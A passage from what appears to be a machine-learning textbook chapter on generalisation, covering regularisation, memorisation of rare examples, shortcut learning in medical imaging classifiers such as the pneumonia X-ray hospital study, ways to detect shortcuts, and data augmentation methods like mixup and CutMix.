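A well-tuned regulariser can remove the peak. In the invented regression with 110 weak features, adding 10 times the sum of squared weights to the training loss cuts the error on new examples from 11.0 to 1.02. The penalty discourages the large weights needed to fit the noise, so most of the noise stays unfitted, while the weight on the real feature shrinks by only about a tenth. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that in linear regression on features of equal variance, the error with the best penalty never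 rises as the data or the model grows. If a network has only just reached 100% training accuracy and does badly on validation data, a stronger regulariser and a larger network are both worth trying.

### The order in which networks learn

Networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they fit individual exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on data with some random labels. Validation accuracy peaked early, while the networks still mispredicted many of the random labels, and fell as they learned those labels. The researchers also trained 100 small networks for one epoch each. On real data, some examples were classified correctly by nearly every network and others by almost none. On random data, the examples varied much less in difficulty.

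The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives a plausible reason. A solution that applies to many examples gets more frequent and more consistent updates, so the network learns it faster. In each epoch, 4,500 pictures of cats with pointed ears all push the weights towards using ears, while one dog labelled "cat" pushes them its own way only once. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports similar behaviour in people. On one behavioural task, both humans and networks started with rules too simple for the data, and both benefited from seeing the simple cases before the exceptions.

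However, a network may learn shortcuts and systematic labelling mistakes early, because these too are patterns shared by many examples.

Grokking is an extreme case, in which the network memorises first and finds the general rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed value, as hours do at 12 on a clock. With half the table for division modulo 97 as training data, training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy took nearly a million steps to catch up. Weight decay more than halved the data the networks needed to generalise.

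Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed the internal workings of a transformer that had learned addition by grokking, meaning that its test accuracy jumped long after it had fit the training data perfectly. The transformer gradually developed a method based on trigonometry well before the jump, which came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Grokking shows that validation accuracy can still improve after staying flat following a perfect fit. But it occurs mainly on small datasets that follow an exact rule, so it is a poor reason to train an ordinary image classifier for a thousand times as long.

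### Cases worth memorising

Sometimes a network has to memorise training examples to do well on new data. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) starts from the fact that many datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of example, such as a bird photographed from directly below. If a kind appears only once in the training set, the training data can't show whether that example is a typical member of a rare kind or a mistake. Ignoring it is safe if it is a mistake, but if it is genuine, a network that ignores it will get later examples of the same kind wrong.

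Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 training images are each the only example of their kind, and each of these kinds makes up one in 50,000 new images. Together, these kinds make up 10% of new images. If a fifth of the 5,000 labels are wrong, a network that memorises all of them can still classify 80% of the new images of these kinds correctly, provided it recognises which kind each belongs to. A network that does not fit the 5,000 images would classify new images of these kinds at chance level, which with a hundred classes means getting almost none right.

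Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this idea in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every training example, they compared how often networks got it right when it was in their training set and when it was not. A large difference means the networks were memorising the example. On CIFAR-100, they found 964 memorised examples that clearly affected accuracy on at least one test image. Removing these examples, under 2% of the training set, cut test accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, about as much as removing 11,000 images at random. Part of the benefit of memorisation may come from leakage, because Barz and Denzler found that hundreds of CIFAR-100 test images have near-duplicates in the training set, and memorising a training image helps a network classify its near-duplicate.

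A language model needs to memorise as well as learn rules. It should learn that "jump" becomes "jumped", and also store the fact that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, *Physical Review X*, November 2026) describes this situation mathematically. A hidden rule sets most of the training labels, and the rest, the "facts", are random. The learner is not told which are which, and has to apply the rule to new inputs and also return the right label for every fact.

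To the learner, the facts look exactly like label noise. A plain linear model could not do both jobs well at any strength of regularisation. Overparameterised models could do much better. Farné and colleagues analysed kernel regression, which behaves like an infinitely wide network that trains only its last layer. Two numbers describe it. The first, a, is the strength of the part of its features that is linear in the inputs, which it uses for the rule. The second, b, is the strength of the remaining part, which it uses to store facts. With a squared-error loss, the penalty that gives the lowest error on the rule is

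a² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b²

where ε is the share of random labels, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a and b both equal to 1, the best penalty is zero when 10% of the labels are random, 0.45 when 20% are, and 4.28 when half are. Up to about 11%, then, fitting every label costs this model nothing on the rule. Above that, a positive penalty improves the rule and makes the model forget some facts. Whether a perfect fit does harm depends on the noise as well as the model.

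Farné and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test whether a model could learn a rule while memorising unrelated facts. The rule was telling cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 pictures of cars, in a training set of 6,144 images. They kept each network's features fixed and refitted only the last layer, with penalties of different strengths. With random, untrained features, the penalty that was best for cats and dogs made the model get many of the car labels wrong. With features learned by a four-layer network, the model still got every car label right at the best penalty. They do not claim to know how training produces such features, or that depth is the cause.

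In their model, kernel regression learns the rule slowly when some labels are random. Four times the data only halves its error on the rule, while the best possible learner would cut the error to a quarter. They leave open whether any network can match that learner and also store the facts. Saravanan studies a version of this question for transformers in *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers*, and describes a small transformer in which one part of the internal representation carries the rule and an independent part is free for the facts.

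### A rule for deciding

Training accuracy should not decide whether a perfect fit is acceptable. Held-out error should, both overall and for each subgroup that matters.

1. Train a second version of the network with stronger regularisation, so that it fits the training set less closely.
2. Compare the two on the same validation set, and treat a difference within the margin of error as a tie.
3. Compare them again on each subgroup, including the rare ones. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a network does worst, is a useful single figure.
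4. If the network with the perfect fit loses, check a sample of the training labels as well as keeping the stronger regulariser, since label noise is the commonest way for a perfect fit to do harm.

The third step matters because memorisation helps most with rare cases, which barely affect the average. In the invented results below, the validation set has 10,000 examples, 500 of them in the rare group.

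| | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Accuracy on the rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak regularisation | 100% | 92.0% | 78% |
| Strong regularisation | 96% | 92.4% | 70% |

The difference in validation accuracy is too small to show which network is better, but the 8-point difference on the rare group is larger than its margin of error of about 5 points. The network with the perfect fit is therefore the better choice here. If many labels were wrong, the other network could easily be the better choice.

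A network that has memorised medical records or private messages may reveal them even if its held-out error is low, so a team with sensitive data has to test for that separately.

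## Finding what a network has learned from biased or narrow data

A randomly split test set cannot reveal a shortcut, so finding one requires separate checks. Having some idea of why training favours shortcuts makes these checks easier to design.

### Why gradient descent takes shortcuts

An invented dataset has 1,000 training examples, each with a label of +1 or −1 and two features, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature always has the same sign as the label but is weak, at +0.05 or −0.05. The shortcut is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 950 examples. In the other 50, the exceptions, it has the wrong sign. In photographs of cows and camels, the core feature might be the animal's shape and the shortcut the grass or sand behind it.

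The simplest network multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the two products and predicts the sign of the sum. Both weights start at zero, so every example has the same loss and equal influence on the first update. The first step therefore changes each weight in proportion to the average of feature × label, which is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the shortcut and 0.05 for the core feature. After this step, the network gets all 950 ordinary examples right and all 50 exceptions wrong.

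The shortcut's weight then climbs to about 2.9, where the network gives 95% probability to the label that matches the shortcut. Each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. The 950 ordinary examples push the shortcut's weight up by 0.05 each and the 50 exceptions push it down by 0.95 each. Both sides total 47.5, so the weight almost stops moving. Only the core weight still gets a small, steady push. With a learning rate of 0.1, the network needs nearly 100,000 steps to get the exceptions right.

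Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved results of this kind for linear classifiers. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, the first training steps change its weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Its influence relative to the core feature then fades as 1/ln t with training time t, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves it.

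They found the same effect in deep networks. In one dataset, a coloured line added to CIFAR-10 images agreed with the label in half the images and disagreed in the other half. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates held no new information, but a network trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the colour.

According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026), a very wide network learns the shortcut first if the shortcut's strength, multiplied by 2p − 1, exceeds the strength of the core feature. The example above easily meets this condition.

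### Memorising the exceptions

A deep network can reach zero training error without the core feature by using the shortcut for most examples and memorising the rest. To see why training might lead to this, suppose each example in the invented dataset also has thousands of weak random features whose squares add up to 1, as in the regression example of the previous section. Suppose too that every training example needs a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

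- Using the core feature takes a weight of 20, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. The squared weight is 400.
- Using the shortcut takes a weight of 1, which leaves the 50 exceptions at −1. Weights on each exception's own random features have to add 2 to its score, which costs 2² = 4 per exception. The squared weights add up to 1 + 50 × 4 = 201.

As in the earlier regression, gradient descent eventually approaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That solution mixes the two methods, but the shortcut contributes 0.61 to each ordinary example's score and the core feature only 0.32, so it still misclassifies any new exception.

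| | Training error | Error on new cases from the same source | Error where the shortcut agrees half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network using the core feature | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions | 0% | 5% | 50% |

Many teams would accept an error of 5%. The generalisation gap is only 5 points, and the other 45 points are a shift gap that appears when the correlation breaks. With 200 exceptions in the training set, memorising them would carry a penalty of 801 instead of 201, and the network would rely mainly on the core feature.

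In real data, core features are clearer in some examples than in others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to fit images by core features alone grow with the number of images. A network can therefore fit the data with smaller weights if it uses the shortcut for most images and the core features only for the few exceptions than if it uses the core features for all of them.

### Why a larger network can do worse

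Larger networks can memorise exceptions more easily. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of many widths to tell blond from non-blond hair in celebrity photographs. Blond men were the rarest group, so a network could use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. The researchers weighted the loss so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally.

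The narrowest network could not fit the whole training set and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wide networks fitted it perfectly and had a lower average test error, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. The narrowest network could not memorise the blond men, so relying on gender would have kept its training loss high.

Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours memorising as few examples as possible. In their synthetic data, the core feature was noisier than the shortcut. A network that used the core feature had to memorise every example that the noise made misleading, while one that used the shortcut had to memorise only the examples where the shortcut failed. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority was large and the shortcut was clear enough compared with the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better.

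Choosing a small network is not a dependable cure. Without the weighting, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every size.

### The pneumonia X-ray study

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported the pneumonia classifier from the first section that recognised hospitals, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

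They measured performance with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off for calling a scan positive.

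Networks trained on data from one hospital system can perform worse at another. A network trained to detect pneumonia on NIH scans had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. The patients' average age was 47 at the NIH and 63 at Mount Sinai. The labels also differed, because Mount Sinai's included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so some of the drop may be concept shift. Neither network was clearly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUCs there are uncertain by about 0.08 either way.

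Pooling the two hospital systems biased the data, because a patient's hospital system now predicted the label. The pooled network scored 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems and 0.815 in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital system alone scored 0.861.

A rough hand calculation reproduces that last figure. The published results imply that Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia scans in the pooled test set and the NIH about 80% of the scans without pneumonia. If one scan is drawn from each group, the probability that the pneumonia scan comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH is 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.74, and the pair is ranked correctly. The probability that both come from the same system is 0.25, and the pair is then a tie, which counts half. The total is about 0.86.

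The pooled network's AUC within each hospital system is more informative, because recognising the system doesn't help to rank scans that all come from it. This AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as for the networks trained on one system. Pooling barely improved how well the network read scans, and the jump to 0.931 came from comparisons between scans from different hospital systems.

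To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system. The overall pneumonia rate was the same in every group, but the rates at the two systems varied between groups. In the table, the AUC for the hospital alone is calculated from those rates, and the other two columns are the study's results.

| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, hospital alone | AUC, network, same two systems | AUC, network, Indiana |
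|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on patients from the same hospital systems, but this improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana scores have wide margins of error, so their exact order means little. Still, the drop from the internal score was statistically significant in all four unequal groups, and the balanced group showed no such drop.

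A separate network trained to recognise the hospital system correctly identified 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. The metal token was a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital system without it. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

The same problem can arise inside one hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency department scans with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8% respectively. Zech and colleagues discovered only by looking through the images that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency scans were stored with inverted colours.

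### A baseline and a source classifier

The easiest check is to train a baseline model on only the suspected shortcut. For tabular information such as hospital, scanner, department or year, a logistic regression is enough. For a shortcut visible in the image, a network can be trained on scans with the medically relevant part, such as the lungs, blacked out. If the baseline scores nearly as well as the full network, the shortcut alone could explain most of the full network's performance.

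This check finds only shortcuts that someone has thought of. A high baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but the network may not use it. Computing the full network's score within each hospital or scanner type, as with the pooled pneumonia network, helps to show whether it does.

A classifier trained to predict the data source can reveal differences that nobody has noticed, such as the inverted colours at Mount Sinai. If it beats chance, the next step is to compare label rates across the sources, because a recognisable source is most dangerous when the rates differ. In Zech's balanced group, where the rates were equal, the network did about as well on patients in Indiana as on patients from the hospitals it was trained on.

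The source of an image is often easy to identify from a network's internal representation of it. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tested ten large pretrained pathology models, which read microscope images of tissue. For nine of them, a classifier could use the model's representation to identify the medical centre an image came from with 93–99% accuracy.

However, a network may represent a feature without using it for the task, as Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. The classifier also misses shortcuts that look the same at every source.

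### Accuracy by subgroup

Researchers can test for a suspected shortcut by labelling it in the test set and comparing performance with and without it. The standard example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A network that relies on drains to identify pneumothorax will do well on patients already under treatment and badly on those not yet diagnosed. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier result in which a network trained on NIH scans had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

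A gap like this does not prove that the network uses drains, since the cases without them may be harder to read. Small subgroups also make accuracy estimates imprecise. If the shortcut fails in 5% of cases, a test set of 1,000 has only 50 such cases, and an accuracy of 50% on them has a margin of error of about ±14 points.

The subgroup labels can also be wrong. For the scans without pneumothorax, Pedersen and colleagues used drain labels that another network had generated. They checked five of these images and found that three labelled "no drain" did contain one. Such errors mix the two groups and can make a real gap look smaller.

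### A test set from another source

Testing a network on data from another source can reveal a shortcut without anyone having to guess what it is. Internal tests missed shortcuts in early COVID-19 classifiers. Many researchers had taken their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections gave away the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data and found that they lost half their predictive performance on scans from other hospitals. Simpler networks did no better. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, cropped the scans to the lungs to remove markings at the edges, but still got an AUC of 1.00 on familiar sources and 0.38, worse than guessing, on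 new ones.

Testing on data from an outside source can miss shortcuts that work at both sources. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between COVID-19 and other scans in both of their datasets, so even the performance that remained on outside data was partly due to a shortcut. Chest drains can also act as a shortcut across hospitals, because they accompany treated pneumothorax at any hospital.

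The choice of outside test data matters too. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, trained ten COVID-19 detectors on scans from 25 British hospital centres. The detectors did adequately on patients from a separate British hospital but poorly on patients from a Spanish one.

A network with a good AUC on outside data may still fail at the cut-off used to call a scan positive. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on NIH scans and tested it at Stanford Hospital. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the AUC stayed above 0.82, but at the cut-off chosen on NIH data the share of cases detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the average AUC rose instead, probably because several radiologists had agreed on the labels there.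 A score on outside data therefore depends on the quality of the outside labels as well as on the network.

### Edited inputs

The most direct way to show that a network uses a suspected shortcut is to change only that feature and see whether the prediction changes. DeGrave and colleagues took a COVID-19 scan and a negative scan and swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when a scan received the marker typical of positive scans and fell when it received the one typical of negative scans. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, changed the predictions significantly less.

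The control is necessary because any crude edit can disturb a network. Some shortcuts, such as the overall texture left by a scanner, are also hard to edit by hand, and generated images can help. *RoentMod* describes a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while preserving the patient's anatomy. Radiologists judged 93% of its images realistic. The paper also showed that models trained to detect several diseases used signs of one disease as a shortcut for detecting another. Edited inputs test only the changes someone decides to make, and do not show how often the shortcut causes errors in practice.

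### What heat maps can show

A heat map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, which can suggest what to test. Heat maps drew attention to the metal token in Zech's study and the side markers in DeGrave's, and the marker swap then confirmed the suspicion about the markers.

A network can rely on signs of which hospital a scan came from even when its heat map is centred on the lungs, because the map shows which regions influenced the prediction but not which features in those regions did. Most regions of Zech's scans contained such signs, and differences in contrast or noise affect the lungs too.

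Heat maps are also poor at flagging individual errors. Chapagai and colleagues found that the brightest point of the map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for at most 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points chosen by radiologists. They then added a measure of how strongly each map concentrated on the chest to an error detector based on the network's confidence, but the detector's AUC never rose by more than 0.011. For one network, concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH and fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one hospital made the detector worse at the other.

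### Whether pretrained models still take shortcuts

Pretraining on many scans does not remove the problem. Sourget and colleagues tested six models pretrained to match medical images, including chest X-rays, with text. Without further training, they used each model to detect pneumothorax, first with positive cases that all had drains and then with positive cases that had none. Five models did better when drains were present, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sixth had done no better than guessing at pneumothorax on another dataset, so its score had little room to fall.

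Pedersen and colleagues kept the weights of MedCLIP, one of the six, fixed and trained simple classifiers on its internal representations, using NIH scans. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than the earlier 0.940 and 0.770. The evidence that pretraining helped is weak because the study relied on the faulty drain labels. A team that adapts a pretrained model should run the same checks on the finished network, since a shortcut may come from pretraining data it has never seen.

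## Augmenting the training data

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples so that a network learns which changes don't affect the label. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but nothing in an untrained network makes it classify the two pictures alike. Adding the mirrored copy to the training data, with the same label, trains it to do so. The training program usually makes new random copies in every epoch and leaves the validation and test images unaltered.

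### How altered copies act as a penalty

Suppose a network gives the output f(t) for each altered copy t of a picture, and the correct output is y. With squared error, the average loss over the copies splits into two parts:

average of (f(t) − y)² = (average of f(t) − y)² + variance of f(t)

The variance term is zero only if the network gives the same output for every copy. For example, if the correct output is 1 and the network gives 0.9 for a photograph and 0.5 for its mirror image, the average loss is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. The squared error of the average output, 0.7, contributes 0.09, and the variance of the two outputs contributes 0.04.

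*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) derives an approximate version for other losses, in models that combine fixed features linearly. The penalty is the variance of the model's score multiplied by half the curvature of the loss. For the logistic loss, used for yes-or-no labels, the multiplier is p(1 − p)/2, where p is the predicted probability, so the penalty is strongest on examples the model is unsure about. Unlike weight decay, which shrinks every weight, augmentation penalises only sensitivity to the chosen alterations.

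### Altering one image at a time

The basic alterations are flips, crops and colour changes. A crop keeps part of the picture, so the object appears in different positions and often at different sizes. Cropping was the most useful regulariser in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues.

Cutout blanks out a random square of a training image. A network that recognises dogs mainly by their faces has to use legs and bodies when the square covers the face. The drawback is that the blank pixels carry no information.

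### Mixing two examples

Mixup blends two training examples and their labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define it as:

mixed input = λ × input A + (1 − λ) × input B

mixed label = λ × label A + (1 − λ) × label B

The program draws the weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which gives values between 0 and 1. With α = 1, all values are equally likely. With α = 0.2, about two-thirds of the draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most mixed images come almost entirely from one picture.

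Suppose mixup combines a cat picture and a dog picture, with a weight λ of 0.7 on the cat. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The label becomes 70% cat and 30% dog, and the loss is −0.7 ln p(cat) − 0.3 ln p(dog). A prediction of 70% cat and 30% dog has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A prediction of 99% cat and 1% dog has a loss of 1.39, so mixup discourages extreme confidence.

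Mixup also keeps the training loss from reaching zero. With α = 1, the lowest possible loss for pairs from different classes averages 0.5. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) notes more generally that a solution is near the optimum when its loss approaches the lowest possible value. A high training loss under mixup is therefore not a sign of underfitting. Training error on unmixed images is a better guide.

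Mixup lowered the test error of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 25.6% to 21.1%. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network benefited more from mixup when trained for longer. Mixup lowered its error from 23.5% to 23.3% with 90 epochs, and from 23.6% to 22.1% with 200.

Mixup also makes wrong labels harder to memorise. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced half the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Ordinary training fitted over 99% of the corrupted labels and ended with a test error of 44.6%. Mixup with α = 32 fitted about 14% of them and ended with a test error of 12.7%.

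Mixup trains on blends of two inputs and gives each one the same blend of their labels, which can be wrong. If an example of class B lies midway between two examples of class A, mixing the two A examples produces inputs close to the B example but labelled A. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimise the ordinary training loss, and shows that mixup does minimise it under mild conditions. Mixup's effect on predicted probabilities can be tiny. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that mixup changes the best weights of a small logistic model whose true probabilities are 25% and 75%. Solving that example numerically gives a predicted probability of 74.8% instead of 75%.

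CutMix (Yun et al., 2019) pastes a rectangle from picture B into picture A and mixes their labels in proportion to area. The rectangle covers a share 1 − λ of the picture, so each side is √(1 − λ) times the corresponding side of the picture. For λ = 0.75 and a picture 224 pixels wide, the patch is 112 pixels wide and the label is 75% A and 25% B. The label can be wrong, because the patch may contain only background, such as the grass behind a dog.

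Yun and colleagues compared the three methods. The table gives error rates.

| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-200 | CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.68% | 16.45% | 3.85% |
| Cutout | 22.93% | 16.53% | 3.10% |
| Mixup | 22.58% | 15.63% | 3.09% |
| CutMix | 21.40% | 14.47% | 2.88% |

In the CutMix paper, Yun and colleagues reported each network's best epoch, which slightly inflates all the results. CutMix's lead over mixup on ImageNet may also be too large, because they tried α = 0.5 and 1 for mixup, while Zhang, Cisse and colleagues had found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 worked on ImageNet and that large values caused underfitting.

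### Automatic policies

Someone still has to decide which alterations to use and how strong to make them. AutoAugment automated this choice by using reinforcement learning to search for a policy, which is a set of operations, each with a probability and a strength. Searching on the full task would have taken too much computation, so it used a small network and part of the data. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) points out that this works only if the best policy for the small task is also best for the large one.

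Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, found that the best augmentation strength on CIFAR-10 increased with the width of the network and the number of training images. The second result is surprising, since small datasets usually need more regularisation. They suggest that strong distortions drown out the signal when there are few images. Smaller training sets still gained more from augmentation, up to 3.0 percentage points compared with 1.5 for larger ones.

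RandAugment replaces AutoAugment's search with two numbers, N and M. For each image, it picks N operations at random from a list of 14, including rotation, shifts, contrast changes and doing nothing, and applies them all at strength M. For CIFAR-100, Cubuk and colleagues chose N and M by trying eight combinations on held-out images. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RandAugment matched AutoAugment at 77.6% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 76.3%. With the larger EfficientNet-B7, it reached 85.0%, compared with 84.4% for AutoAugment and 84.0% for the baseline.

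*TrivialAugment* (2021) removes the tuning altogether. It applies one random operation to each image at a random strength.

The table below gives starting points for all these methods. The settings for flips, colour and small crops come from *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022). The ImageNet crop setting comes from *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024). The rest come from the papers that introduced or compared the methods.

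| Method | Usual setting |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | Half of the images |
| Crop, 32 × 32 images | Add 4 black pixels on every side, then cut out a random 32 × 32 square |
| Crop, ImageNet | Keep 8% to 100% of the area, with an aspect ratio from 3:4 to 4:3, and resize |
| Colour | Scale contrast, hue and brightness by random factors from 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Cutout | A 16 × 16 square on CIFAR, 112 × 112 on ImageNet |
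| Mixup | α from 0.1 to 0.4 on ImageNet, 1 on CIFAR |
| CutMix | α = 1 |
| RandAugment | N of 1 or 2, M from 2 to 14 |
| TrivialAugment | Nothing to set |

### How much real data augmentation is worth

Geiping and colleagues measured the value of augmentation as a number of real images. They used CINIC-10, a larger collection of small photographs with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They first trained ResNet-18 networks without augmentation on between 1,000 and 192,000 images. Then they trained networks with augmentation on 48,000 images and worked out how many images would have given the same accuracy without augmentation. Every run had the same number of training steps.

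| Augmentation of 48,000 images | Equivalent number of unaugmented images |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flips and crops | 182,000 |
| Crops | 124,000 |
| Horizontal flips | 90,000 |
| Vertical flips | 60,000 |
| Colour changes | 45,000 |
| Blur | 36,000 |

Flips and crops together helped as much as having nearly four times the data, while blur gave worse results than no augmentation. The benefit depends on the network. With 32 fixed copies of each image, flips and crops were equivalent to having about 4 times the data for ResNet-18, but only 1.6 times for a ConvMixer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images.

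The benefits of augmentation also depend on how much data there is. With 50,000 images, TrivialAugment was worth about 100,000 extra ones, but its value fell quickly as the dataset grew. Flips alone were worth less at first but still helped at 350,000 images, according to curves fitted to the results. Geiping and colleagues explain this difference by noting that TrivialAugment's copies are varied but unlike real photographs, while flipped photographs are realistic but add little variety. When they replaced each image with a single copy altered by TrivialAugment, flips and crops, the 48,000 images were worth only 70% as much as the originals. With four such copies of each, they were worth twice as much.

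Augmented copies can be useful even if they look unlike anything in the test data. In another experiment, each class consisted of rotations of a single photograph. Adding flips and crops lowered the test error, even though they produced images that no rotation of the photograph could.

Later work supports the idea that variety matters more than training the network to ignore particular changes. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) studied DINOv2, which trains a network without labels to give similar representations to different crops of one picture. Earlier studies of such methods had found that removing one augmentation, such as colour changes, lowered ImageNet accuracy by at least 10 points. Moutakanni and colleagues applied the same colour changes to all crops of a picture, so the network saw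 more varied images but was not trained to ignore colour, and it lost little accuracy. With a large enough dataset and longer training, they could drop every augmentation except cropping and masking, and a classifier trained on the representations reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet.

Cropping alone also did better than the full set of augmentations on five of six satellite and medical datasets, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. Augmentations tuned on everyday photographs may therefore be a poor choice for other images. On traffic signs, however, dropping only the colour changes and similar edits made results 4 points worse.

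### Text

Few changes to a sentence are certain to leave its label alone. Masking, the textual counterpart of Cutout, hides random words. Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into good and bad, and the program hides each word with a probability of 10%. The review "not a good film" then loses its "not" in a tenth of its copies, which become wrongly labelled examples. The same masking does little harm if the label is the topic, because several words usually indicate it. (Language models also use masking in pretraining, where the hidden words are themselves the labels.)

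Paraphrasing rewords an example while aiming to keep its meaning. People or a language model can write the paraphrases, or a translation system can translate each sentence into another language and back. A paraphrase may soften a complaint or drop a detail that the label depends on, so someone should compare a sample with the originals. Paraphrases also tend to share the style of the person or model that wrote them. If the real inputs are hurried messages full of spelling mistakes, a thousand tidy paraphrases add less variety than a thousand real messages would.

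### Examples from generative models

A generative model learns to produce new examples like those it was trained on. If it was trained only on the team's own training set, it can't add information missing from that set, though its assumptions about how examples vary may still help. A model pretrained on other data can add information from that data.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that generated examples help most when real ones are scarce:

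- *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples* (2025) compared generated records with repeated copies of the real records on seven small datasets. The generated records were significantly better, and repetition sometimes did worse than no augmentation. However, the study reports the best result for each dataset over several generators and amounts, which flatters the generated data.
- In *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (2026), the proposed generator beat no augmentation at small sample sizes, and its advantage shrank as the data grew. A competing method never beat no augmentation at any size. On two datasets about wine, the best generated examples only matched the original ones.
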